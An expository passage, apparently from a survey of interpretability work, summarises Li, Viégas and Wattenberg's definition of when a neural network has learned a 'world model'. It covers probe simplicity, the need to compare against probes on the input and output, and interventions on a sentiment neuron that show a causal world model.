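The same questions arise when researchers say that a network has a "world model", an internal representation of the situation that its input describes. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition that requires a simple function to recover the state of the world from the activations. The researcher must specify in advance which functions count as simple. Li and colleagues give linear maps, single neurons and two-layer MLPs with a limited number of units as possible choices, but do not choose among them.

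Under one definition, a network has "learned" a world model only if no function about as simple as the probe can recover that model from the input. This is close to the argument from difficulty, and it partly makes up for not specifying which probes are allowed. A researcher who uses an MLP probe must also show that no comparable MLP can do the same from the input, so a more expressive probe has to beat a stronger baseline. For example, an MLP probe that predicts the exclusive-or of two input features would fail this test, because an MLP can compute that from the input, but one that predicts the factors of a large number would pass.

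This condition can be hard to meet. Li and colleagues note that simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of the world, so they think more work is needed to show that the coordinates Gurnee and Tegmark found in language models are learned in this sense. Comparing a linear probe on the activations with one on the input can also be unfair if the activations have many more entries, because the probe on the activations then has more weights. In that case, they suggest replacing the trained network with a random function as a control.

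The model must also not be readable from the output by an equally simple function. It is unsurprising, for example, if a network trained to classify sentiment represents sentiment.

A network can have a world model without using it, so Li and colleagues separately define a "causal" world model as one that determines at least some aspect of the output. Their example is a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked the writer's sentiment. Fixing the neuron at one value made the network write negative reviews, and fixing it at another made it write positive ones. On ordinary inputs, a property could predict the output because both depend on something else, so Li and colleagues recommend checking the relationship on activations that no ordinary input would produce.
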